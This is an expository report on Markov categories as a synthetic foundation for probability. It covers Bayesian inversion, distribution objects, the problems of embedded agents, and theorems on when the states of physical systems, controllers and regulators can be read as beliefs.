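# Synthetic probability theory as a foundation for the beliefs of embedded agents

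## Markov categories and what an embedded agent needs from probability

Synthetic probability theory founds probability on rules for combining random processes, without specifying what a random process consists of. The usual foundation, due to Kolmogorov, starts instead with a set of outcomes, a family of subsets that count as events, and a measure that assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. In the synthetic approach, this construction is one of several models of the rules. The best developed version of the rules is the definition of a *Markov category*.

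An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about, made of the same stuff and smaller than the whole. Every real agent is embedded. The textbook account of rational belief, however, describes an observer outside the world who lists all the ways the world might be and crosses some off as data arrive. Few authors have asked directly whether axioms for processes suit an embedded agent better than measures do, so most links between theorems about Markov categories and problems about agents are inferences rather than published results.

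### What "synthetic" means

The word "synthetic" comes from geometry. Euclid's geometry is synthetic because it reasons from axioms that leave open what points and lines are. Descartes's analytic geometry replaces a point with a pair of numbers and a line with an equation, so calculation can in principle settle any particular question. In *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, Fritz (2019) draws this comparison with geometry, and also likens working directly with measures to programming in machine code and the axioms to a high-level language.

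A theorem that follows from the axioms for a Markov category holds in every model of them, just as a theorem proved from only the Euclidean axioms that hyperbolic geometry shares holds in both geometries. Fritz derives abstract versions of several classical theorems about sufficient statistics (summaries of data that lose no information about an unknown parameter), including Basu's theorem. Measure theory is still needed, because someone has to show that a given model satisfies the axioms, and Fritz grants that part of the difficulty of the old proofs moves to this step.

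The idea behind Markov categories predates the name. Lawvere considered the category of measurable spaces and random maps in 1962, and in 1982 Giry reconstructed it from an operation that sends each space to the space of probability measures on it. Golubtsov studied nearly the same axioms under the name "information transformers". Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, rediscovered the axioms in computer science and used string diagrams to work out conditioning. Fritz then gave the structure its present name and developed much of its theory.

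### The axioms

A Markov category has objects, which are types of value such as "test result" or "real number", and maps between them. In the cases that matter for probability, a map $f: X \to Y$ is a *kernel*, which takes a value of type $X$ and returns a random value of type $Y$. *From Moore-Penrose to Markov via Gauss* (2025) describes this as "a function with random outcomes".

Formally, a Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category with a copy map and a delete map on every object. The symmetric monoidal structure provides two ways to combine maps. Maps $f: X \to Y$ and $g: Y \to Z$ have a composite $g \circ f: X \to Z$, which runs $f$ and then $g$. Maps $f: A \to X$ and $g: B \to Y$ have a product $f \otimes g: A \otimes B \to X \otimes Y$, which runs the two side by side with no interaction. The structure also includes an identity map on each object, a swap map that exchanges two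 values, and a unit object $I$, which carries no data. A map $I \to X$ has no input, so it amounts to a probability distribution on $X$ and is called a *state*.

Copying and deleting are maps $\mathrm{copy}_X: X \to X \otimes X$ and $\mathrm{del}_X: X \to I$, subject to

$$(\mathrm{copy} \otimes \mathrm{id}) \circ \mathrm{copy} = (\mathrm{id} \otimes \mathrm{copy}) \circ \mathrm{copy}, \qquad \mathrm{swap} \circ \mathrm{copy} = \mathrm{copy}, \qquad (\mathrm{id} \otimes \mathrm{del}) \circ \mathrm{copy} = \mathrm{id}.$$

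It makes no difference which of two copies one copies again, the copies are interchangeable, and copying a value and then throwing one copy away leaves the value as it was. To copy or delete a pair is to copy or delete each half. One axiom remains, and it applies to every map $f: X \to Y$:

$$\mathrm{del}_Y \circ f = \mathrm{del}_X.$$

Running a process and discarding its output comes to the same as discarding its input. No process can fail to produce an output, in other words. (Partial Markov categories, which matter for Newcomb's problem, drop this axiom.)

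People in the field mostly draw all this as *string diagrams*, in which wires stand for objects and boxes for maps, with time running up the page. Stacking boxes composes them, and placing them side by side runs them in parallel. A dot where one wire splits into two is a copy, a wire that stops at a dot is a deletion, and a state is a triangle with wires leaving only from the top. The axiom about deletion then lets one erase any box whose outputs all stop at dots. Joyal and Street proved a theorem, which Cho and Jacobs cite, that an equation follows from the symmetric monoidal axioms exactly when the diagrams of its two sides match up to deformation, so diagrams can be used in proofs.

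The simplest probabilistic model is FinStoch. Its objects are finite sets and its maps are stochastic matrices, that is, tables of non-negative numbers $f(y|x)$ with $\sum_y f(y|x) = 1$ for each $x$. Composition is matrix multiplication, and parallel running multiplies entries:

$$(g \circ f)(z|x) = \sum_y g(z|y)\, f(y|x), \qquad (f \otimes g)(x,y|a,b) = f(x|a)\, g(y|b).$$

The entry $\mathrm{copy}(x_1, x_2 | x_0)$ is 1 when all three values agree and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{del}$ is a row of ones. With one column per input, the axiom $\mathrm{del} \circ f = \mathrm{del}$ means that every column of $f$ sums to one.

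The usual setting for continuous quantities is BorelStoch. Its objects are standard Borel spaces, which include finite sets, the real line and most spaces used in practice. Its maps are measurable kernels, and the sum in the composition rule becomes an integral. The axioms of a Markov category do not involve numbers, however. *Random Variables, Conditional Independence and Categories of Abstract Sample Spaces* (2025) treats Markov categories as a general framework for nondeterministic processes, such as the generation of fresh names in a computer program.

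### Copying a coin toss

Deletion slides through every map. Copying does not, and a coin shows why. Let the state $\psi$ give heads with probability $p$. Toss the coin once and write the result down twice, and the four outcomes HH, HT, TH, TT have probabilities

$$\mathrm{copy} \circ \psi = (p,\; 0,\; 0,\; 1-p).$$

Toss two such coins, and they have probabilities

$$\psi \otimes \psi = (p^2,\; p(1-p),\; (1-p)p,\; (1-p)^2).$$

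Flipping a fair coin once and copying the result gives the distribution $(\tfrac12, 0, 0, \tfrac12)$ over the pairs HH, HT, TH and TT, while flipping it twice independently gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the two distributions agree only if $p = p^2$, which means the coin always lands the same way.

This gives a definition of determinism that never mentions chance. A map $f: X \to Y$ is *deterministic* if running it once and copying the output equals copying the input and running it twice:

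$$\mathrm{copy}_Y \circ f = (f \otimes f) \circ \mathrm{copy}_X.$$

The deterministic maps in FinStoch are the matrices of zeros and ones, or ordinary functions, and in BorelStoch they are the measurable functions. Fritz points out that if one admits all measurable spaces, a state can be deterministic by the definition without being concentrated at any point. An example is an uncountable set in which only the countable subsets and their complements count as events, with every countable set given probability 0 and every complement probability 1. Fritz takes this as evidence that the category of all measurable spaces is not the best setting for measure-theoretic probability.

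The two joint states of the coin above have the same *marginals*, meaning the states left after deleting one of the two outputs, but they differ in how the outputs are correlated. If every map were deterministic, the marginals would determine the joint state, and the subject would be trivial. The difference matters to an agent because if it mistakes two records of one observation for two separate observations, it counts the same evidence twice.

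### Conditionals and Bayes' rule

Cho and Jacobs sum up conditional probability as "joint = conditional · marginal". A *conditional* of a map $f: A \to X \otimes Y$ is a map $f_{|X}: X \otimes A \to Y$ that recovers the second output from the first output and the input:

$$f(x, y \mid a) = f_{|X}(y \mid x, a)\, f(x \mid a).$$

In FinStoch this is an equation between numbers. In a general Markov category the letters only show how the morphisms are wired together, and a letter that appears twice on the right means that its wire is copied.

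A Markov category *has conditionals* if every such $f$ has one. The axioms do not guarantee this. Fritz gives the example of stochastic matrices with negative entries allowed. These still form a Markov category, but a joint state can put weights $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ on two outcomes that share the same $x$. The marginal at $x$ is then zero, and multiplying it by a conditional cannot give $\tfrac12$. *Partial Markov Categories* (2025) uses "Markov category" only for those that have conditionals. This report follows Fritz's wider usage.

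Bayesian inversion is a special case. Start with a state $m$ on $A$ (the prior) and a map $f: A \to X$ (the way hidden causes produce data). Draw a value from $m$, copy it, keep one copy and feed the other to $f$. This gives a joint state on $A \otimes X$, and a *Bayesian inverse* $f^\dagger: X \to A$ is a conditional of that joint state in the backward direction:

$$f(x|a)\, m(a) = f^\dagger(a|x)\, (f \circ m)(x).$$

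Take a disease that one person in a hundred has, and a test that comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. With columns in the order sick, healthy and rows in the order positive, negative,

$$m = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 \\ 0.99 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad t \circ m = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0585 \\ 0.9415 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying each column of $t$ by its prior weight gives the joint state:

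$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.0090 & 0.0495 \\ 0.0010 & 0.9405 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now divide each row by its total and turn the rows into columns. The result is the inverse, with columns for positive and negative and rows for sick and healthy:

$$t^\dagger \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.154 & 0.001 \\ 0.846 & 0.999 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left entry is the probability of disease after a positive test, and the steps that produced it were

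$$t^\dagger(\text{sick} \mid +) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0090}{0.0585} \approx 0.154,$$

which is Bayes' rule. The same holds for any finite sets: dividing the defining equation by $(f \circ m)(x)$ gives the textbook formula. *Inverses, disintegrations, and Bayesian inversion in quantum Markov categories* (2020) makes the identification in matrix entries. As a check, $t^\dagger \circ (t \circ m)$ gives back the prior of 0.01 and 0.99.

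Cho and Jacobs apply the same method to a larger example. They take a standard table recording the weather and whether people played outside on 14 days, and extract four maps from "play", one each to outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. Then they combine these maps side by side and invert the result. For a sunny, cool, humid and windy day, the inverse gives a probability of 0.205 for play, the same figure as in the machine-learning textbook they took the data from.

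Inversion also respects composition. If data pass through stage $f$ and then stage $g$, then $(g \circ f)^\dagger$ equals $f^\dagger \circ g^\dagger$, so one can invert a chain of sensors one stage at a time. Fritz shows that this holds in every Markov category with conditionals, which settles a question that Clerc, Danos, Dahlqvist and Garnier left open. The equality needs a qualification because Bayesian inverses are not quite unique.

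### Equal almost surely

Suppose the laboratory's form has a third box, "sample spoiled", and the model gives this result probability zero. The matrix $t^\dagger$ now needs a third column, which can be any distribution over sick and healthy, because both sides of the defining equation are zero for this result whatever the column holds.

Two maps $f, g: X \to Y$ are *almost surely equal* with respect to a map $p$ into $X$ if they give the same result when one copies the output of $p$, keeps one copy and feeds the other to $f$ or to $g$:

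$$(\mathrm{id} \otimes f) \circ \mathrm{copy} \circ p = (\mathrm{id} \otimes g) \circ \mathrm{copy} \circ p.$$

In FinStoch this means $f$ and $g$ agree on every $x$ that $p$ can produce. In BorelStoch, when $p$ is a state, it means they agree outside a set of probability zero. Any two Bayesian inverses of the same map are almost surely equal with respect to $f \circ m$, the agent's prediction of the data.

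Adding axioms to the framework cannot make conditionals unique without making the theory trivial. Fritz proves that if a Markov category has conditionals and they are always unique, then any two maps with the same source and target are equal. The proof uses the map that copies a value of $Y$, and a conditional that recovers the second copy from the first copy and the original. "Return the first copy" and "return the original" are both correct conditionals, because the two inputs always agree when they come from copying. If conditionals were unique, these would be the same map on all of $Y \otimes Y$, including pairs whose members differ. Applying both to the outputs of two arbitrary maps $f, g: X \to Y$, run on copies of one input, then gives $f = g$.

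So conditioning on an event of probability zero requires dividing by zero in classical probability, whereas in the synthetic version the conditional can be chosen freely there. This is convenient for proving theorems, because the conditional is a map defined everywhere. It gives little help to an agent that has just observed an event it assigned probability zero, since being allowed to believe anything is no more useful to it than an undefined answer. The convenience can also disappear under stricter standards of proof. Sargsyan (2026) verified in the proof assistant Cubical Agda that finite distributions form a Markov category, but found that defining conditioning on an event constructively requires a witness that the event's probability is not zero. Sargsyan therefore begins with distributions that have full support.

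### Models with and without conditionals

Whether conditionals exist depends on which spaces and which maps one admits.

| Model | Maps | Conditionals? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinStoch: finite sets | stochastic matrices | yes | divide the joint by the marginal; fill columns of weight zero at will |
| BorelStoch: standard Borel spaces | measurable kernels | yes | a measure-theoretic existence theorem |
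| Stoch: all measurable spaces | measurable kernels | no | some joint distributions have no regular conditional probability |
| Gauss: the spaces $\mathbb{R}^n$ | a linear map plus Gaussian noise | yes | an explicit matrix formula |
| Compact Hausdorff spaces | continuous kernels | no | conditionals are rarely continuous |
| Sets with non-empty subsets | each input goes to a non-empty set of possible outputs | yes | keep the outputs compatible with what one observed |

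All but the last verdict come from Fritz. The difficult part for BorelStoch is showing that the conditional depends measurably on the extra input $a$. Fritz credits a recent proof by Bogachev and Malofeev, while *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2020) traces the result to a textbook by Kallenberg.

In Gauss, the category of Gaussian maps, an agent's updated belief can be calculated explicitly. Suppose a hidden quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument adds independent noise with the same mean and variance. Given a reading $r$, Fritz's formula gives a Gaussian belief with mean $r/2$ and variance $\tfrac12$. This belief is uniquely determined even though every exact reading has probability zero, because changing it at a single reading would make the map from readings to beliefs no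 longer Gaussian.

In the last row's model, a map records which outputs are possible for each input, but not how likely they are. *Partializations of Markov categories* (2025) calls this a "possibilistic" analogue of FinStoch. Fritz defines the finite version and leaves its study to later work. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) lists the powerset model among the categories with conditionals. Conditioning in this model eliminates possibilities. Given an input $a$ and an observed $x$, the conditional returns every $y$ for which the pair $(x, y)$ was possible, or all of $Y$ if there is none. One can check directly that this satisfies the chain rule.

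A "no" in the table can result from the restriction on maps as well as from the spaces. A joint distribution on compact spaces may have a measurable conditional that is discontinuous, which the model excludes only because it allows only continuous maps. For an agent made of physical parts, restrictions on the maps may well be realistic, and then the existence of a posterior in BorelStoch is of little use to the agent.

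### Beliefs as values

So far a belief about $X$ has been a state, which is a map and not a value that another map could take as its input. An agent that reasons about beliefs, its own or someone else's, needs them as values. Fritz and colleagues define a *distribution object* for $X$ as an object $PX$ with a sampling map $\mathrm{samp}: PX \to X$, such that every map $f: A \to X$ arises from exactly one deterministic map $f^\sharp: A \to PX$:

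$$f = \mathrm{samp} \circ f^\sharp.$$

Each random process thus splits into a deterministic map that computes a distribution and a standard sampling step that draws from it. When the process has no input, this gives a one-to-one correspondence between states on $X$ and deterministic states on $PX$, which are the abstract version of its points. A deterministic map $\delta: X \to PX$ sends each value to the distribution concentrated on it, and sampling from that distribution returns the value.

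A coin whose chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, each with probability one half, can be described by a state on $PX$, where $X$ has the two values heads and tails. If we sample from it once, we get heads with probability one half, as with a fair coin. If we copy the unknown bias and sample from each copy, we get two heads with probability $\tfrac12(0.2^2 + 0.8^2) = 0.34$, whereas two flips of a fair coin give 0.25. The state on $PX$ therefore contains information that the averaged distribution has lost, and copying the bias before sampling reveals it.

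BorelStoch has distribution objects, where $PX$ is the space of probability measures on $X$, but FinStoch and Gauss do not. In FinStoch, there are infinitely many stochastic matrices between two given finite sets (leaving trivial cases aside) but only finitely many functions, so no finite $PX$ can put the two in one-to-one correspondence. In Gauss, a sampling map would carry a fixed amount of noise. By the composition rule, a deterministic map placed in front of it cannot change that amount, so it could never produce Gaussians of every variance. Fritz and colleagues do not discuss agents, but the finite case matters for them because an agent with finitely many memory states cannot hold every possible belief about even a single coin as a distinct value.

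The paper's main result, an abstract form of the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem, uses this extra structure. It concerns two experiments $f$ and $g$ on the same unknown parameter. Each induces a distribution over posteriors, which is a state on a distribution object. The theorem is that one can obtain the results of $g$ by adding noise to those of $f$ if and only if the posteriors from $f$ are a spread-out version of the posteriors from $g$. In BorelStoch this holds for any standard Borel parameter space, with a fixed prior and up to a set of parameter values with prior probability zero.

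### An agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show what makes an embedded agent different. Alexei plays a video game with clear inputs and outputs. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he doesn't need to think about himself to play it. Emmy is part of the environment she acts on. Because she is smaller than that environment, she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. Such a model would also have to include her own thinking.

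A short program can generate a very large world, so the argument from size rules out storing the world's detail but not necessarily its laws. An agent that has the laws but cannot work out their consequences, which include the agent itself, still lacks the predictions that Bayesian updating requires.

The assumption that fails here has a name. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Its value is easy to see in a formula. Suppose an agent predicts with a weighted average $\xi$ of its hypotheses, in which the true environment $\mu$ has weight $w > 0$. Then $\xi(x) \geq w\,\mu(x)$ for every possible run of data $x$, and so

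$$-\log \xi(x) \leq -\log \mu(x) + \log \frac{1}{w}.$$

If an agent's prior gives weight $w$ to the true hypothesis, its total surprise exceeds that of someone who knew the truth by at most $\log(1/w)$, no matter how much data it sees. This is about ten bits if $w$ is one in a thousand. If $w = 0$, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, averages over all computable environments and gives each a positive weight. But Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

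Markov categories do not assume realizability, but they also do not solve the problems that arise when it fails. In BorelStoch, a Bayesian inverse exists for any prior and any set of hypotheses, whether or not the hypotheses include the true one. The definition determines the inverse only almost surely with respect to $f \circ m$, the distribution of data the agent expects, and does not mention the distribution that the world follows. If the world produces data to which the agent gave probability zero, the theory does not constrain the posterior that the agent then needs.

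An embedded agent is hard to model with classical probability for four reasons: it faces endless data and unlimited hypotheses, it can receive evidence of probability zero, it has beliefs about itself, and it is uncertain about mathematics.

An embedded agent keeps receiving observations and has no natural point at which to stop adding hypotheses, so it needs distributions over infinite sequences and over spaces of functions or programs. The axioms above combine only finitely many objects at a time, so infinite products have to be added separately. If the truth lies outside even the largest hypothesis space, a single distribution may be the wrong way to represent a belief, and some authors instead use a set of distributions, called a credal set.

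Anyone who measures a continuous quantity routinely gets evidence that had probability zero. An agent that knows what it will do may also have to condition on an event of probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either five or ten dollars and knows which it will take. When it computes the expected value of the other action by conditioning, it divides zero by zero.

An agent that predicts its own choices, or those of another agent that is predicting it, needs beliefs about beliefs. A distribution object supplies the values that such beliefs range over, but not a consistent way for the predictions to refer to one another.

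Uncertainty about mathematics is a deeper problem. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but for any given deterministic game he already knows what each sequence of button presses will do. Emmy doesn't, because she has only finite time to work it out. A Markov category by itself cannot represent her uncertainty, because if two ways of composing deterministic maps give equal results, they are the same map, whether or not anyone has done the calculation.

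## When the states of a physical system count as beliefs

So far a belief has been a mathematical object, either a distribution or a point of a distribution object. An embedded agent has to store its beliefs in physical states, such as the charge in a memory chip, and a charge is not by itself a probability. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proposes that physical states count as beliefs if they change in response to data in the way Bayes' rule requires the beliefs they represent to change. This condition is an equation between string diagrams, so it makes sense in any Markov category.

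### The consistency equation

A *machine* has a set $Y$ of internal states, a set $S$ of sensor inputs and an update kernel $\gamma(y'|y,s)$, the probability that the machine moves from state $y$ to state $y'$ when it receives input $s$. To interpret the machine as a reasoner with beliefs, an observer adds an assumed model of the world and an *interpretation map* $\psi$. The model consists of a set $H$ of hidden states and a kernel $\kappa(h',s|h)$, the probability that the world moves from $h$ to $h'$ and emits the sensor value $s$. The interpretation map specifies the probability $\psi(h|y)$ that the machine is taken to assign to $h$ when it is in state $y$. The observer uses $\psi$ as a deterministic map $\psi^\sharp: Y \to PH$ from physical states to beliefs, and does not sample from it.

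Together these fix what a machine in state $y$ expects to happen next:

$$p(h',s|y) = \sum_h \kappa(h',s|h)\,\psi(h|y), \qquad p(s|y) = \sum_{h'} p(h',s|y).$$

The *consistency equation*, for finite sets, is then

$$p(h',s|y)\,\gamma(y'|y,s) = p(s|y)\,\gamma(y'|y,s)\,\psi(h'|y').$$

For any transition that can happen, $\gamma$ cancels. If the machine gave the input a positive probability, one can also divide by $p(s|y)$:

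$$\psi(h'|y') = \frac{p(h',s|y)}{p(s|y)}.$$

Every state the machine can enter after an input must carry the Bayesian posterior for that input. If the machine's previous belief gave the input probability zero, the new state may carry any belief. If the hidden state never changes, $\kappa$ reduces to a likelihood $\phi(s|h)$ and the condition becomes $\psi(h|y)\,\phi(s|h) = p(s|y)\,\psi(h|y')$.

Statisticians already use a version of this idea, the *conjugate prior*. This is a family of distributions for which, if the prior is in the family, the posterior is too, so one can update a few parameters instead of calculating the whole posterior from scratch. For a deterministic machine and a fixed hidden state, the consistency equation is exactly Jacobs's earlier string-diagram definition of a conjugate prior, with the physical state as the parameters. In *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure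 of Bayesian Filtering*, Virgo (2023) later derived both conjugate priors and *Bayesian filtering*, which tracks a changing hidden state, from a single categorical construction.

The equation concerns one step, but Virgo and colleagues prove that a deterministic machine that satisfies it also has the correct posterior after any finite sequence of inputs. The proof uses only diagrams, so it covers continuous spaces as well as finite ones.

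### A register that counts heads

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, and the two are equally likely at the start. A register holds a whole number $k$, which goes up by one for each head and down by one for each tail. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 3/4 coin by $0.75/0.25 = 3$, and each tail divides them by 3. The odds after any sequence are therefore $3^k$, and the interpretation map is

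$$\psi(\tfrac34 \mid k) = \frac{3^k}{1+3^k}.$$

A count of 0 means 1/2, a count of 1 means 3/4, and a count of 2 means 9/10. One more head should take 9/10 to 27/28, which is what a count of 3 means. The equation holds at every step, although the register contains no probabilities and does no division. (This is an example from the 2021 paper, whose printed formula for $\psi$ contains a misprint.)

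Now suppose the register saturates at 2, so that another head leaves it there. That state would have to represent both 9/10 and 27/28. Assigning different beliefs to the states doesn't solve the problem. A belief that another head leaves unchanged must be certain of one coin or the other. Since either coin can land tails, a tail wouldn't change that certainty, so the states below 2 must be certain of the same coin too.

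The argument extends to every finite register. If the belief starts strictly between 0 and 1, it keeps changing as heads keep coming up, and each of the infinitely many new beliefs needs its own state. So no physical memory of fixed size can satisfy the equation for this coin, unless its beliefs are certainties that no toss can shift. Finite machines can satisfy the equation when the evidence is conclusive. One example from Virgo and colleagues has three states, which mean "undecided", "certainly the first" and "certainly the second", and its inputs fully reveal the hidden state. But evidence about the world is seldom conclusive, and Virgo and colleagues leave a consistency equation for approximate inference to future work.

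The register also does not determine what it is a belief about. If the two possible biases are 1/3 and 2/3, the odds are $2^k$, and a count of 2 means a probability of 4/5. With the original biases and prior odds of nine to one, the odds are $9 \cdot 3^k$. A larger machine could count heads and tails separately, starting both counts at 1. Its states can be read as beliefs about a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1, or, using the difference of the counts, as beliefs about which of the two original biases the coin has. Both readings satisfy the equation, but after three heads and a tail, the first gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads and the second gives it 0.7.

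A consistent belief can also be false. If the original register receives strictly alternating heads and tails, its count goes back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. An onlooker would soon predict every toss. Under the interpretation above, the register's belief moves between 1/2 and 3/4 and never reflects the pattern, because its supposed world contains only independent tosses. Virgo and colleagues intend this. The equation involves only the machine's dynamics and the observer's choices, so a good reasoner moved to the wrong environment still counts as a reasoner. Work on the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory of how systems come to infer their surroundings, instead derives the supposed world from the actual one, so the two cannot differ in this way.

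### Controllers that track their environment

Engineers have a much older use of the word "model". The *internal model principle* of control theory is a group of results showing that a controller which cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects the principle with interpretation maps. It treats deterministic systems in discrete time and makes four assumptions.

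1. The environment runs on its own. The *plant*, the thing to be controlled, responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant.
2. There is a set $S^*$ of joint states, all of which meet the target, such that from every starting point the whole system eventually enters $S^*$ and stays there.
3. Inside $S^*$, the controller's next state depends only on its present state and not on the plant.
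4. Each environment state that occurs in $S^*$ occurs in exactly one joint state there.

For systems without inputs, $M$ *models* $X$ if there is a function $\mu$ from the states of $X$ onto those of $M$ that commutes with the dynamics, meaning that updating $X$ and then applying $\mu$ gives the same result as applying $\mu$ and then updating $M$. If the first three assumptions hold, the controller, restricted to the states it takes in $S^*$, models the whole system, including itself, inside $S^*$. If the fourth also holds, it models the environment, restricted to the states that occur in $S^*$. This second theorem is the classical one, due to Hepburn and Wonham.

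The Bayesian part uses the Markov category of sets and non-empty subsets, where a belief is a set of possibilities without weights. Baltieri and colleagues prove that whenever $M$ models $X$ and neither has inputs, the map

$$\psi(m) = \{x : \mu(x) = m\}$$

satisfies the consistency equation. The supposed world is a blurred copy of $X$: after each update, the hidden state may be any state that $\mu$ cannot distinguish from the true one. Take an environment that cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3 and a controller that alternates between "even" and "odd". In the state "even" its belief is $\{0,2\}$, and one step later, in the state "odd", its belief is $\{1,3\}$.

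This is a benefit of the synthetic approach, since a definition designed for probabilities applies unchanged where there are none. The filtering that the definition identifies is rudimentary, though. The controller stays in step with the environment, but observations don't affect its posterior, and beliefs attached to different states never overlap. The assumptions are also strong. A controller that has to correct for noise to stay within a tolerance violates the third assumption, and Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth is hard to motivate.

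### Good regulators

In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex, and researchers in artificial life have since built many devices that work with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for all regulators by changing what it means to have a model.

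The agent has states $X$, a function $r(x)$ that gives its action, and a function $u(x,s)$ that gives its next state after sensor value $s$. The environment has states $Y$ and a function $e(y,a) = (y',s)$ that gives its next state and a sensor value. The coupled system is deterministic and runs in discrete time. An observer picks a *good set* $G$ of pairs $(x,y)$. The agent is a *good regulator* if some non-empty set $R \subseteq G$ is *forward-closed*, meaning that the coupled system never leaves $R$ once it enters.

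The subjective counterpart uses two maps from agent states to sets of environment states, $\psi(x)$ for what the agent believes possible and $\phi(x)$ for what satisfies its goal. The belief map is consistent if, for every $x$ and $s$,

$$\{\,y' : (y',s) = e(y, r(x)) \text{ for some } y \in \psi(x)\,\} \subseteq \psi(u(x,s)).$$

The left side is everything compatible with the old belief, the action and the new reading. The inclusion lets the agent forget, so its new belief can be vaguer than the evidence warrants, but that belief cannot rule out anything compatible with the evidence. The agent is a *subjective good regulator* if $\psi$ is consistent, $\psi(x)$ lies inside $\phi(x)$ for every $x$, and $\psi(x)$ is non-empty for at least one $x$.

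According to the theorem, the two definitions agree. For any sets $G$ and $R$ of pairs, $R$ meets the three conditions for good regulation (non-empty, inside $G$, forward-closed) exactly when the agent counts as a subjective good regulator under the maps

$$\psi(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in R\}, \qquad \phi(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in G\},$$

where the world it has beliefs about is the environment $(Y,e)$ itself. The proof matches the conditions one by one. $R$ is forward-closed exactly when $\psi$ is consistent, $R$ is non-empty exactly when some belief is, and $R$ lies inside $G$ exactly when the beliefs lie inside the goals.

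The same device with the same goal can have different beliefs depending on the choice of regulating set $R$. For example, a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat switches the heater on if the room is at 20 degrees or below, and off if it is at 21 or above. The goal is to keep the room between 19 and 22 degrees. One regulating set is the two-step cycle between (on, 20) and (off, 21). Under it, the thermostat, when on, is certain that the room is at exactly 20 degrees. The largest regulating set adds four more pairs, so "on" means only that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, and "off" that it is between 20 and 22.

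The theorem applies widely because its hypotheses are weak. $R$ may be tiny, so an agent that succeeds from a single starting point qualifies. Even if the good set constrains the agent's own state, such as its body temperature, the model is still a model of its environment. However, Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend the theorem to random systems.

### Beliefs together with goals

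In the good regulator theorem, the goal requires only that the agent's actions keep it inside the good set. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) requires the actions to be optimal. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem with hidden states, actions, sensor readings and rewards. A machine counts as solving one if its beliefs satisfy the consistency equation, adjusted for the effect of its actions, and if in each of its own states it takes the action that is optimal for the belief attached to that state. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978.

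In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute beliefs to a system using only its behaviour, not its internal states. Taking the intentional stance, a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, means predicting a thing as one would a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the paper, an observer attributes beliefs and a goal together by imagining an environment with a success signal that the system cannot see. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability that success happens at least once.

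The attributed beliefs then update by Bayes' rule, except that they are also conditioned on the system not having succeeded yet, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*. Suppose that the system's first step either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and leads to situation X, or fails and leads to situation Y, and that the system cannot tell which has happened. In X, action A would bring a second success. In Y, only action B would bring the first. Ordinary conditioning gives X probability 0.9, which favours A. But the optimal action is B, because a second success adds nothing, so the belief that fits optimal behaviour is that the system is in Y. McGregor and colleagues also show that one can always restore ordinary filtering by choosing another permissible environment, in which success can occur only once.

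When a system's memory is limited, its best behaviour may have no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering. A driver who must take the second of two identical exits, but cannot remember whether the first has gone by, does better by turning off at random than by following any fixed rule. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, find that the best memoryless behaviour in a version of this old problem is random and has no such attribution. They prove that such an attribution still exists if the class of available behaviours is closed under splicing, which means that the system can switch from one behaviour to another after any given history. An agent with too little memory to recognise the history cannot switch in this way.

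### How much an interpretation proves

Every machine has some interpretation, because if $H$ has a single element, every state carries the same belief and the equation holds automatically. The good regulator theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has one state and, on this reading, the unchanging belief that the door and its surroundings are somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose states change with each clue, and leave open how to measure the difference.

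Even if we rule out constant beliefs, we can still interpret any deterministic machine with finitely many inputs as a consistent reasoner. We suppose that its world contains an exact copy of it, which receives random inputs, updates by the same rule and passes each input on to the original. We then interpret the original as certain that the copy is in the same state as itself. This interpretation satisfies the consistency equation, and the machine's beliefs change whenever its state does. The saturating register therefore qualifies as a reasoner about another saturating register, although it fails as a reasoner about the coin.

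Behaviour is no more selective as a criterion. McGregor and colleagues prove that a behaviour is uniquely best for some imagined environment if and only if it is deterministic. Any deterministic behaviour is uniquely best in an environment where the first departure from it permanently rules out success. A random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if it is optimal, they must all do equally well, so it cannot be uniquely best. They regard this result as a kind of no-go theorem for distinguishing agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

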